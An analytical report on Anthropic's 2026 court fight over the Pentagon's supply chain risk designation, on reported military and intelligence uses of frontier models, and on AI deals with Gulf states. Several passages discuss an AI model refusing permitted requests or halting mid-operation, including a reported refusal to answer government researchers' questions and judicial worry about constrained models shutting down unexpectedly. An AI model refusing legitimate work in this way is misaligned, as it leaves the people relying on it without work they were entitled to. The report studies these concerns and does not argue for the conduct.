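Hegseth had made his determination under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge it in two different courts. One law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company excluded under it can petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Congress passed the other, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that global supply chains left military computer systems open to attack. Anthropic challenged the designation under that law in a federal court in San Francisco, together with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. It filed both cases on 9 March.

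The laws define the danger differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Section 4713 refers to "any person" instead of an adversary and also includes the risk that someone might "otherwise manipulate" a product.

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the measures in March and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had argued openly over a contract. In his memo, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change its behaviour, in the middle of an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it can't, because a deployed model does not change by itself, the company cannot access it or see what the Department asks it, and the Department tests each new version before using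 it. The government did not dispute this. It argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws, a risk Lin thought applied to any supplier, and that it had lost "trust" in Anthropic.

She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps that Congress requires. The secretary must tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they were inadequate, but Hegseth sent six identical notices that didn't discuss any such measures.

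Lin's most serious finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. In his memo, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Nobody on the government's side had mentioned a supply chain risk until the talks became public. The government replied that it would have made the same judgement if Anthropic had refused quietly, and that officials out to punish speech wouldn't have kept negotiating. Lin thought they could have wanted both to make a public example of Anthropic and to reach a deal.

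The breadth of the measures supports Lin's view. Trump's order covered agencies with no part in national security, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. In April, White House officials were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage. At the hearing, Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

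The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined him and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour. The majority held that a product can be a risk under section 4713 even if its maker means no harm.

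| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile motive | Required, and absent | Not required |
| Punishment for speech | Yes | No, the dispute was about a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Harmless error |
| Less drastic measures | No sign that Hegseth considered any | The Department showed that none would do |
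| Result | Designation, Trump's order and contractor ban unlawful | Exclusion from Department contracts stands |

The majority relied on three main pieces of evidence. First, Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. Second, according to Steptoe, Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would violate its terms. Third, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates to it. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

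The first two look weak against the record in California. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The episode about an operation seems to be one that Lin also examined. In her account, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude in a conversation with a software vendor, the company did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told the Department before the designation that he had no objection to it. When a model is updated, the Department decides whether to install the new version.

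Training is better evidence, because a developer can train a model to refuse some requests, and no set of tests will include every order a commander might give. But this is true of every model trained to refuse anything. OpenAI also keeps control of the safety filters that run alongside its models in the cloud, whereas the monitoring on Claude Gov cannot intervene and doesn't report to Anthropic. If the danger is a system that stops in the middle of an operation, OpenAI's arrangement deserves at least as much scrutiny as Anthropic's.

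Henderson thought that section 4713 requires the same malicious intent as the older law, and that Hegseth had therefore used it unlawfully. There is a good textual argument for her reading, because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with "sabotage", and courts often interpret a general word in light of the specific ones before it. The majority can answer that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 although an existing law said "adversary", and presumably chose the different wording deliberately.

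The two courts disagree less about supply chains than the results suggest. The D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's reading of section 3252 or her conclusion that Anthropic had no bad motive. They do conflict over speech. Lin found that officials punished Anthropic for criticising them, while the D.C. Circuit found that officials excluded the company for refusing a term they considered essential. The courts differ partly because Lin was also judging Trump's order and the ban on contractors, which are very hard to explain as ordinary purchasing decisions. Still, Hegseth made both designations on the same day and for the same reasons, so it would be odd if only one was retaliation.

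On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). That claim is hard to accept, because a law firm's note published by Mondaq concludes that, after this ruling, ordinary training, safety guardrails and contractual limits can all count as "manipulation" if they might disrupt a government function, and every supplier of frontier models uses at least one of these.

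The petition was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. It cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

For now, the Department may exclude Claude from its contracts, but a contractor can still use it for unrelated business. As of mid-October, the Department had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly, according to Steptoe.

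### Two exceptions or more?

Michael gave a new account of the dispute in a CNBC interview on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He said, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that Anthropic forbids using its software for "battlefield management applications" and for "weapons development". He argued that because most of the Department's suppliers develop weapons, a product they are forbidden to use for that purpose is a risk to the supply chain. Amodei has said throughout that Anthropic asks for only two exceptions.

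The evidence favours Amodei's account of the terms Anthropic offered the Department. Lin treated it as undisputed that the company had agreed to give up most restrictions and held out for two. Amodei lists operational planning, which is at least close to battlefield management, among the Department's existing uses of Claude. He also offered to work with the Department on making autonomous weapons more reliable, which would be odd if the company forbade all weapons development. In the parts of his March memo that Lin quotes, Michael complains about terms stricter than the law, bad publicity and Anthropic wanting a say in operations, but he doesn't mention either of the bans he described in November.

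Michael may still be right about the terms that apply to other customers. If Anthropic agreed to drop "most" restrictions, there must have been more than two. The new contract never took effect. A missile manufacturer that buys Claude in the ordinary way comes under Anthropic's general usage policy, and Anthropic kept its ban on weapons when it made its first exceptions for government in 2024. Michael was partly talking about such manufacturers. The Department had also asked Anthropic to allow its contractors all lawful uses, so it matters whether Anthropic's offer covered them. Anthropic could clear this up by publishing its final offer.

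Michael made a more damaging claim in a court declaration. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Department that it would have to call the company "in real time" for permission to make an exception to a red line. Lin described this as an offer to allow exceptions, and it would be more permissive than a flat ban. But a company executive would then decide, perhaps during an attack, whether the armed forces could do something the law allowed. If Michael's account is accurate, this arrangement fits badly with Amodei's statement in March that no private company should be involved in operational decisions. A flat ban would have been easier to reconcile with that statement.

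### Who speaks for the voters?

Hegseth argued that the commander-in-chief and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This democratic argument is serious, despite the insults around it. Voters can remove a president who misuses the army, but not Amodei. Elected politicians have passed laws on war and surveillance, and a supplier that adds its own rules replaces their judgement with its own. Amodei's views on surveillance may be admirable, but another executive might refuse to let the army use his company's product to defend an ally he disliked.

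The practical argument is just as strong. Commanders plan around what their equipment will do. If a model helping to intercept a missile refuses an instruction, nobody has time to appeal to the supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a careful version of this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He agrees with Lin that invoking national security must not end judicial review, and accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he says she gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

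Suppliers can frustrate a lawful policy. Over the past fifteen years several drug companies, including Pfizer, have refused to let American states use their products in executions. Elected legislatures had made executions legal in those states, but some states struggled to find the drugs and postponed executions or turned to other methods. Supporters of the death penalty could fairly say that the companies had obstructed a policy chosen by voters, though the companies could reply that they had only declined to take part.

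If every AI developer refused the same military use, the Department might find itself in the position of those states. It was not in that position in February 2026, when it could still use Grok if Anthropic withheld Claude. Hegseth said that he had many other suppliers to choose from, so it is difficult to see how Anthropic could have exercised the "veto power" he accused it of trying to seize.

The phrase "any lawful use" also leaves open who decides what is lawful. The executive's own lawyers decide first, often in secret. The elected government includes Congress as well as the president, but the rule that AI suppliers must accept all lawful uses came from a memorandum by Hegseth. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to keep a strike from stopping production. He was elected and the need was arguably urgent, but the Supreme Court ruled that he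 could not do it without authority from Congress.

New technology makes this problem worse. In Amodei's example, legislators wrote the rules on buying Americans' data before AI could turn that data into a profile of every citizen. Such surveillance may be lawful only because Congress has not yet addressed it, so it would be a stretch to say that voters have chosen it.

Amodei has no democratic mandate, but he doesn't need one to turn down a sale. Lin and Amodei both say that the Department is free to choose its suppliers, and Thayer concedes that a company may decline government business, so they disagree little on the central point. After the oral argument in May, Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observed that the Department could have ended its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement. Amodei had offered to help it do so.

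The remaining dispute is whether the government may punish a company that refuses its demands, as well as decline to buy from it. The defence-of-democracy argument gives a strong reason to say no. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and American officials have often cited it as a reason not to trust Chinese technology companies. If a company's freedom to refuse the state is part of what makes a democracy worth defending, the United States gives up some of its advantage over China when it punishes a company for refusing. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Anthropic argues in its petition, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

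The comparison with China has limits. Anthropic criticised the president's decision in public, sued his government, won one of its two cases and kept its other customers. On 19 November it completed a share offering that raised $81.3 billion, the largest ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It is hard to imagine a Chinese developer doing any of this. But Anthropic owes much of this outcome to Lin, whose injunction lifted the widest of the government's measures within a month. The company had estimated that the full set would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and a smaller supplier might not have survived long enough to benefit from an injunction.

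Democracies sometimes compel companies to help them fight, and the Defense Production Act exists for that purpose. Had Hegseth used it, he would have relied on a power Congress created to require production, and he would have had to argue openly that the country needed Claude. It is uncertain whether the Act could also force a developer to give up contractual limits, and a court would probably have had to decide. If the government really could not do without the product, using the Act would still have been more honest than calling the supplier a security risk.

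### Limits made by Congress

A statute would address the democratic objections to both sides, because neither a company's chief executive nor the secretary of war would set the limits alone. It would bind every supplier, whereas the Department can currently avoid Anthropic's limits by buying from xAI. It could also cover civilian agencies, which contracts with the Department do not.

Members of Congress have proposed legislation on both of Anthropic's red lines. Senator Mark Kelly's provision in the Senate's defence bill deals with lethal force. On surveillance, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in April 2024, but the Senate did not. The act would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain. Amodei complains that the law allows these purchases.

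Congress could also state whether section 4713 applies to a supplier with no hostile intent, a question that divided the D.C. Circuit. Unless Congress does so, the government could keep using the law against a company whose limits are stricter than those Congress adopts.

A law that requires "human responsibility" can be as vague as a contract that requires "appropriate" human judgement. Congress is also slow, whereas developers release new models every few months, so companies will probably keep encountering uses that no legislator has considered. Kelly's provision covers only one of the two disputed uses. Even if it becomes law, the limits on mass surveillance with frontier models will still depend heavily on what each supplier negotiates, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling has made it riskier to negotiate hard.

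## What have the models been used for in military and intelligence work?

Anthropic and the Department spent months arguing about what Claude might be asked to do. Much less is clear about what the models have already done, because the operations are secret and most accounts come from unnamed sources. Those sources may well be right, but official statements, company statements and anonymous tips deserve different degrees of trust, and one news story often mixes all three. The table separates them, and a dash marks a gap in the public record.

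| Case | Confirmed by a government | Stated by a company | Reported from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence and planning | Claude in use since 2024 | Intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning, cyber operations | Mythos at the National Security Agency |
| Capture of Nicolás Maduro | A dispute about Claude and an unnamed operation | — | Claude used through Palantir, in an unknown role |
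| Strikes on Iran | "Advanced AI tools", no model named | Palantir still using Claude in March, no operation named | Claude used for intelligence, target identification and simulation |
| Israeli surveillance of Palestinians | — | The Defence Ministry used Microsoft's storage and AI services | Recordings of phone calls on Microsoft's servers |
| US immigration enforcement | Language models that summarise tips, no model named | — | — |
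| Ukraine | Drones that steer themselves to a target | Palantir's claim to do most of the targeting | — |

### Reading, translating and planning

Most of the confirmed use is office work. *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro* (Martinez, 2026) reports that court papers in Anthropic's case describe processing classified documents, summarising threat assessments and translating intercepted material. The Department of War has used Claude Gov since March 2025. A D.C. Circuit order from April, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), states that the Department began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", but does not name the operations.

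RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development and offensive cyber operations among the permitted uses. At least for the Department's own use, this is hard to reconcile with Emil Michael's complaint in November that Anthropic forbids weapons development.

Few uses fit the stated purpose of defending democracy better than intelligence work, since a democracy is easier to defend if it can read a hostile army's messages sooner. But translating those messages is just as useful for planning an attack, and nobody has published figures on how much of the work is for defence.

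The work did not stop everywhere when Donald Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports from around April that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos. The agency is part of the Department of War, which had declared Anthropic a security risk the month before.

### The capture of Maduro

On 3 January 2026 US forces bombed targets across Caracas, captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. Venezuela's defence ministry said the raid killed 83 people, according to a Guardian report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US military allegedly used Anthropic AI in Venezuelan president's abduction*.

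Six weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the forces had used Claude through Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to The Straits Times' *US used Anthropic’s AI model Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*. Semana's *Confirman que Estados Unidos usó inteligencia artificial para capturar a Nicolás Maduro* describes two similar reports. Axios spoke to two people with knowledge of the operation but could not establish what Claude did in it, and Semafor reported that Claude was on the screens of officials following the capture. Anthropic said it could not comment on whether Claude "was used for any specific operation", in a statement carried by WRGA News.

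In September some outlets overstated a D.C. Circuit ruling by announcing that it had confirmed the story. The opinion refers only to a "sensitive overseas military operation". Anthropic had put press reports about Maduro into the record, as RedState and Martinez both explain, and the judges only noted its suggestion that the operation might have aimed to capture a foreign head of state. Semana used "confirm" in its headline but conceded in the article that the ruling doesn't establish what Claude processed. The government has confirmed that there was an argument about Claude and some operation abroad, but the link to Venezuela still depends on journalists' sources. Three newsrooms reported much the same thing, which makes the link likely, though they may have spoken to some of the same people.

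The Department had looser terms than ordinary customers, and neither of the two uses those terms still prohibited obviously covers planning a raid. Several early reports implied that the raid had broken Anthropic's ban on using Claude for violence, but that ban was in the rules for ordinary customers.

It is doubtful that the raid defended a democracy. Maduro was an autocrat who had stayed in power after the 2024 election, which he lost heavily according to the opposition's copies of the tally sheets. But an attack is not defensive just because its target is an autocrat. Washington treated him as an indicted criminal and drug trafficking as a threat to Americans. Amnesty International concluded that the operation was an unlawful use of force that violated the UN Charter, according to Amnesty International USA's *Recommendations for FY27 National Defense Authorization Act NDAA Markup* (2026).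 The charter allows force with the Security Council's approval or in self-defence against an armed attack, and drug trafficking is not an armed attack in the usual sense. The raid is also hard to describe as a rescue of Venezuelan democracy, since Maduro's own vice-president took over from him.

### The strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order to stop using Anthropic. Within hours, the Wall Street Journal reported that the strikes had used the company's technology, and NBC, CBS and the Washington Post soon published their own accounts. Drawing on these reports, Abiri writes that, by multiple accounts, Claude was the main AI tool of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, and was used within Palantir's Maven platform for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. On 5 March,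 Semafor's *Anthropic begins last-ditch talks to save DoD deal* said that the military was still using Claude to plan attacks.

The military's continued use of Claude did not defy the president, because his order gave the Department six months to phase it out. Abiri thinks the military kept Claude because it was too deeply embedded to remove, which was probably true in March. By October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, was saying that the Pentagon had already replaced it with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*), though Palantir had strong reason to make the change sound painless.

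Early in the war, Pete Hegseth said that the military uses AI but would not say whether it was doing so in Iran, according to CNA's *US military's reported use of Claude raises questions about AI in warfare*. The military later confirmed using "advanced AI tools" there and said that humans make the final calls, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, but it did not name a model. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, said on 12 March that his company was "still using" Claude, without linking it to Iran. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for Venezuela because an official confirmation and an on-the-record remark are both consistent with the unnamed sources' accounts.

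Claude's exact role remains uncertain. Experts told CNA, as an informed guess, that it was probably helping to make sense of the battlefield, process information about targets already hit and analyse satellite images. The Washington Post's sources went further, describing a system that ranked targets by importance.

A platform such as Maven collects satellite images, drone video and intercepted messages, and recognition software marks possible targets. A language model can then summarise what is known about each one and help rank them. The ranking matters because officers may not have time to examine every target. Suppose the model lists 300 and they have time for 50. A person still approves every strike, but the ranking determines which 250 nobody looks at that day. If the model has missed a reason not to strike a building, the officer may approve the strike without learning of it.

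The two countries reportedly hit nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) treats that figure as a sign that AI has sped up killing. That may be true, but planners could have vetted many of those targets months earlier, so the pace of the bombing is weak evidence of how quickly they reviewed targets. The time officers spent on each target would be better evidence, but the military has given no such figures in its public statements.

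Iran is an autocracy, and the case that the war was defensive is stronger here than in Venezuela. Iran had fired missiles at Israel in 2024 and had supplied weapons to groups that attacked Israelis and Americans. But the United States and Israel struck first in this war. Governments that accept a right to strike first usually limit it to cases where an attack is imminent, and the two sides dispute whether Iran was about to attack anyone. Claude could do its work equally well whether or not an attack was imminent, so its performance can't show whether the war was defensive.

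### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Israel's army has combined its own targeting systems, such as Lavender, with services from American companies. In *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch says it has documented the army's use of automated tools in Gaza, some of which use AI. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that by March 2024 the army's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI was nearly 200 times what it had been just before Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. The uses included transcribing and translating intercepted communications. OpenAI said it had no partnership with Israel's military, which could buy the models through Microsoft's cloud.

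In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. The calls came from the West Bank as well as Gaza, and sources in the unit said it had used them to prepare air strikes. Three months earlier, Microsoft had announced that it had found no evidence of anyone using its products to harm people in Gaza. It investigated again after the report, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence for parts of the report and had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Defence Ministry.

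Smith said that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians and applies this rule in every country. The rule is broader than the red lines AI developers have drawn for the Pentagon, which protect people in the United States. Microsoft enforced it by reviewing its own business records, without reading its customer's data, but only after journalists had told it where to look.

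The withdrawal was narrow, and Microsoft kept its other Israeli contracts. The Guardian reported that the unit had planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud. Amnesty International and its co-signatories mention reports that Google and Amazon agreed to suspend their terms of service in contracts with the Israeli government. If those reports are correct, the two companies might have had no rule to invoke for a similar withdrawal.

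Israel had a real defensive purpose after Hamas's attack, and Hamas has allowed no elections in Gaza since it took control in 2007. That purpose justifies listening to Hamas commanders, but not storing the calls of a whole population, including people in the West Bank, where Hamas doesn't govern and the Israeli army does much of the policing.

### Immigration enforcement

Palantir has supplied software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports migrants, for more than a decade. In 2025 ICE agreed to pay it about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help choose whom to deport and track who has left. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, published a list of its AI uses. It includes a Palantir tool that uses commercial language models to translate and summarise tips from the public. The department did not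 name the models' developers in the list. Other contractors provide older kinds of AI, such as the face recognition in Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use on people in the street.

There is no good public evidence that ICE used Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Homeland Security's leadership told staff to block Anthropic's tools across the department after Trump's order. Some employees could presumably use the tools before then, but that doesn't show that immigration agents used Claude.

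The defence-of-democracy argument does not justify translating tips for ICE, because the work involves no autocratic adversary. Translating a tip is harmless in itself, and a democracy may enforce its immigration laws, but a developer that wants to supply ICE needs a different justification, based on ordinary law enforcement. It must also address the risks to the rights of people living in the United States.

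### Ukraine

Ukraine is the kind of case the developers' argument is meant to cover, because an autocracy invaded it and it is fighting on its own territory. It has postponed elections under martial law, but a country doesn't need a perfect democratic record to be entitled to repel an invasion.

Ukraine has deployed drones that can identify and strike targets without human intervention, according to CNA. Amodei describes the weapons in use there as partially autonomous and "vital to the defense of democracy". Both descriptions may be accurate, because the drones vary. In one common design, a pilot picks a target on a screen and the drone tracks its image for the last part of the flight, even if jamming cuts the radio link. This can be done by a small recognition model on a cheap chip, whereas a frontier model is far too large to run on the drone.

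Palantir has a bigger part in the war in Ukraine. Karp claimed in 2023 that it was responsible for most of the targeting there, but outsiders cannot check this. The German company Helsing has supplied attack drones. Much less is public about the use of frontier models. American analysts may well use them to translate Russian messages and pass the results to Kyiv, but that is a guess. Ukraine is the war that best fits the developers' argument, yet the strongest reports of frontier models being used in combat operations come from Venezuela and Iran, where the United States attacked first.

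### Why the supplier often cannot see

A developer that runs its own service can look at what customers type. But on a classified network, the developer usually hands over a finished model, and a contractor or cloud company installs it on machines cut off from the internet. The requests and answers stay on those machines. People need a security clearance to see them, and leaking them is a crime.

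Anthropic cannot see the Department's requests. This helped the company in the California case, but it also weakens its red lines, because Anthropic could not tell if the Department broke the usage policy set for it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California calls that policy "a purely contractual limit", which the company has no technical means of enforcing.

OpenAI says its cloud deployment and cleared staff let it see more of how its models are used. The Department may have wanted the models themselves to interfere less. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) revealed that a contract document called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and officials dispute whether the phrase made it into the final contract, according to *Pentagon Demanded OpenAI Build AI That 'Rarely Says No' to Military Orders*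 (Puri, 2026). The wording matters because a model's refusal is one of the few limits that still works when nobody from the company is watching.

The contracts released so far do not record what anyone asked a model to do, so the public has to rely on the Department's own account or on leaks. Congress can find out more, because its intelligence and armed services committees can question officials in secret. Some lawmakers called for more oversight during the Iran campaign.

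### Should a supplier judge single operations?

Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in early March that they don't get to make operational decisions, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nu aveți dreptul să luați decizii operaționale”*. He said they might think the strike on Iran was good and the invasion of Venezuela bad, but they had no say in either. Amodei takes the same view, writing that Anthropic has never objected to a particular operation.

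There is a good case for AI developers not approving individual military operations, just as a lorry maker does not approve each convoy. A developer sees even less of an operation than a lorry maker might, and has no access to the intelligence behind it. A supplier that approved one raid and blocked the next would be useless to an army.

The developers are more closely involved than the comparison with lorries implies, though. Biddle found that all four companies had agreed, in their 2025 Pentagon contracts, to exchange information with the Department. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told him that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Microsoft's example also suggests a middle course, since the company judged a continuing practice and stopped supporting it without ruling on any single air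 strike.

Anthropic says it has never objected to an operation, but one of its executives contacted Palantir after the Maduro raid. Scientific American says the executive asked about Claude's use, while NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience* (2026) says, citing Axios, that the company raised concerns about it. The court record doesn't establish whether the executive was worried about morality, legality or Claude's ability to do the job. But Amodei told the Department that he had no objection, so the claim seems accurate as a description of the company's official position. It is also an easy claim to make, because the company cannot see most operations. A supplier that judges none of them can fairly say that it equips a democracy, but it would have to know what its models were used for to say that they defend democracy.

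Amnesty International and many other organisations draw a harsher conclusion in their joint statement of 16 June. They argue that when AI produces targets this quickly, human review becomes a formality, and that neither a "human in the loop" nor guardrails in the model can currently prevent this. They say companies that cannot prevent abuses should not sign military contracts, and states should stop using AI in targeting. PAX and Privacy International reached a similar view of human control that month in *When algorithms go to war* (2026).

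The joint statement relies on NBC's investigation for its claim that the military used Claude in Iran, so it does not independently confirm it. Its main contribution is an argument about companies that cannot see how their models are used. The signatories say that if a supplier cannot know whether it is contributing to a war crime, that is a reason to stay out. The weakness is how much this would forbid. Companies would have to refuse every army that commits "possible violations" of international law, which few armies at war could avoid, and states would have to stop exporting AI targeting systems altogether, so Ukraine would lose help too.

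Amnesty had written to Anthropic and OpenAI before publication, and only OpenAI replied. In its letter of 12 May, OpenAI (2026) argued that the use of AI in conflict is increasingly unavoidable, so the relevant question is how to limit the harm. It listed its three red lines and said that guardrails in the models and embedded staff would support them. It did not mention Iran or any other operation. More than two months after the agreement, it still described these safeguards largely in the future tense ("We will incorporate technical guardrails"). It said that if it found a breach, it would "work with the Department to remediate", a milder response than termination, which it had said in February was an option.

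## Do the same companies sell to autocracies or take their money?

The armed forces that reportedly used frontier models in Venezuela, Iran and Gaza answer to elected governments, but the models' developers also do business with unelected ones, chiefly the Persian Gulf monarchies. The United States treats the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar and Saudi Arabia as partners. V-Dem classes the UAE and Qatar as closed autocracies, the same category as China, and in recent years Freedom House has scored Saudi Arabia within a point or two of China.

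A developer can sell shares to an autocratic Gulf government, run a data centre on its territory or sell it access to a model. These dealings carry different risks, though critics often group them together as "Gulf money".

| Dealing | What the government gains | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Profit, and perhaps goodwill | Pressure on a company that wants more money later |
| A data centre | Advanced chips on its own soil | Seizure, theft of the model, attack by an enemy |
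| Use of a model | The model's abilities, immediately | Misuse against its own people or its neighbours |

A fund with non-voting shares can't direct the company, and a government with a data centre on its territory can't necessarily use the models that run there. Of the three arrangements, selling access is the one that puts the technology in the government's hands, although it looks the most ordinary.

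### "Democratic AI" in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps governments build data centres and adopt its products. In a statement on the programme's security, OpenAI says it wants a broad coalition "to promote U.S.-built democratic AI", as an alternative to AI that authoritarian governments would use to consolidate power. Partner countries also commit to investing in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project in the United States. The statement contains several security conditions but none about how a partner country governs.

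The programme's first project was Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI announced that same month with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. A G42 company, Khazna, is building the site, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the computers. Projects in Norway and Britain followed within months, so OpenAI opened the programme to both democracies and autocracies.

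The plans for Stargate UAE are much larger than what exists. It is supposed to reach 1 gigawatt, inside a campus of 5 gigawatts. In October 2025 only the first phase of 200 megawatts, 4 per cent of the planned campus, had a completion date, according to Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE*. In June the builders still expected to finish that phase in the third quarter of 2026, as Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026) reported. It was "almost finished" in October, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. The cost has risen by half from the original estimate, according to Cabral's *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (2026).

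The builders also need American permission for the chips. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The approvals that followed were much smaller. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements. If each chip needs a little over two kilowatts, including cooling, 35,000 of them would use about 80 megawatts, less than half the capacity of the first phase. American companies operating in the UAE, such as Microsoft, get their own licences, so G42's allowance is only part of the total. But the full campus would need about two million such chips. While most of it is unbuilt, Washington has a good deal of leverage over the UAE because it can refuse the next licence.

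OpenAI says that, under its own safeguards, nobody will get access to its models or information systems without its direct approval, and that it protects the models with encryption and security built into the hardware. It will also review each new model before deploying it, because some may carry risks that are "incompatible with certain deployment environments". In principle, OpenAI could therefore keep its most dangerous models out of Abu Dhabi, but its statement does not name any model or country to which this applies.

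### Selling models to the Emirati state

OpenAI also sells to the Emirati state. On 2 November 2026 it signed a multi-year agreement with G42 and ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company. ADNOC will use OpenAI's agents to plan oilfields and estimate each barrel's value before pumping it, according to Gulf News' *ADNOC tasks OpenAI agents with valuing every oil barrel*. More than 40,000 ADNOC employees already have ChatGPT. Entrepreneur Middle East's *ADNOC Makes AI History With OpenAI and G42 Partnership* (2026) adds that the system combines OpenAI's models with G42's computing infrastructure in the UAE.

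Oil pays for much of the Emirati state, so a better-run ADNOC makes that state stronger, although valuing oil is not repression and a Norwegian state company might buy the same product. Other deals are closer to government. Gulf News' *How the Gulf is shaping the future of artificial intelligence* reports that OpenAI signed four further agreements on the same day with Abu Dhabi government bodies and leading companies. They cover financial analysis and the introduction of AI into public administration, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026). Public administration could mean renewing driving licences or deciding whose permit to refuse, so much depends on which offices use the models.

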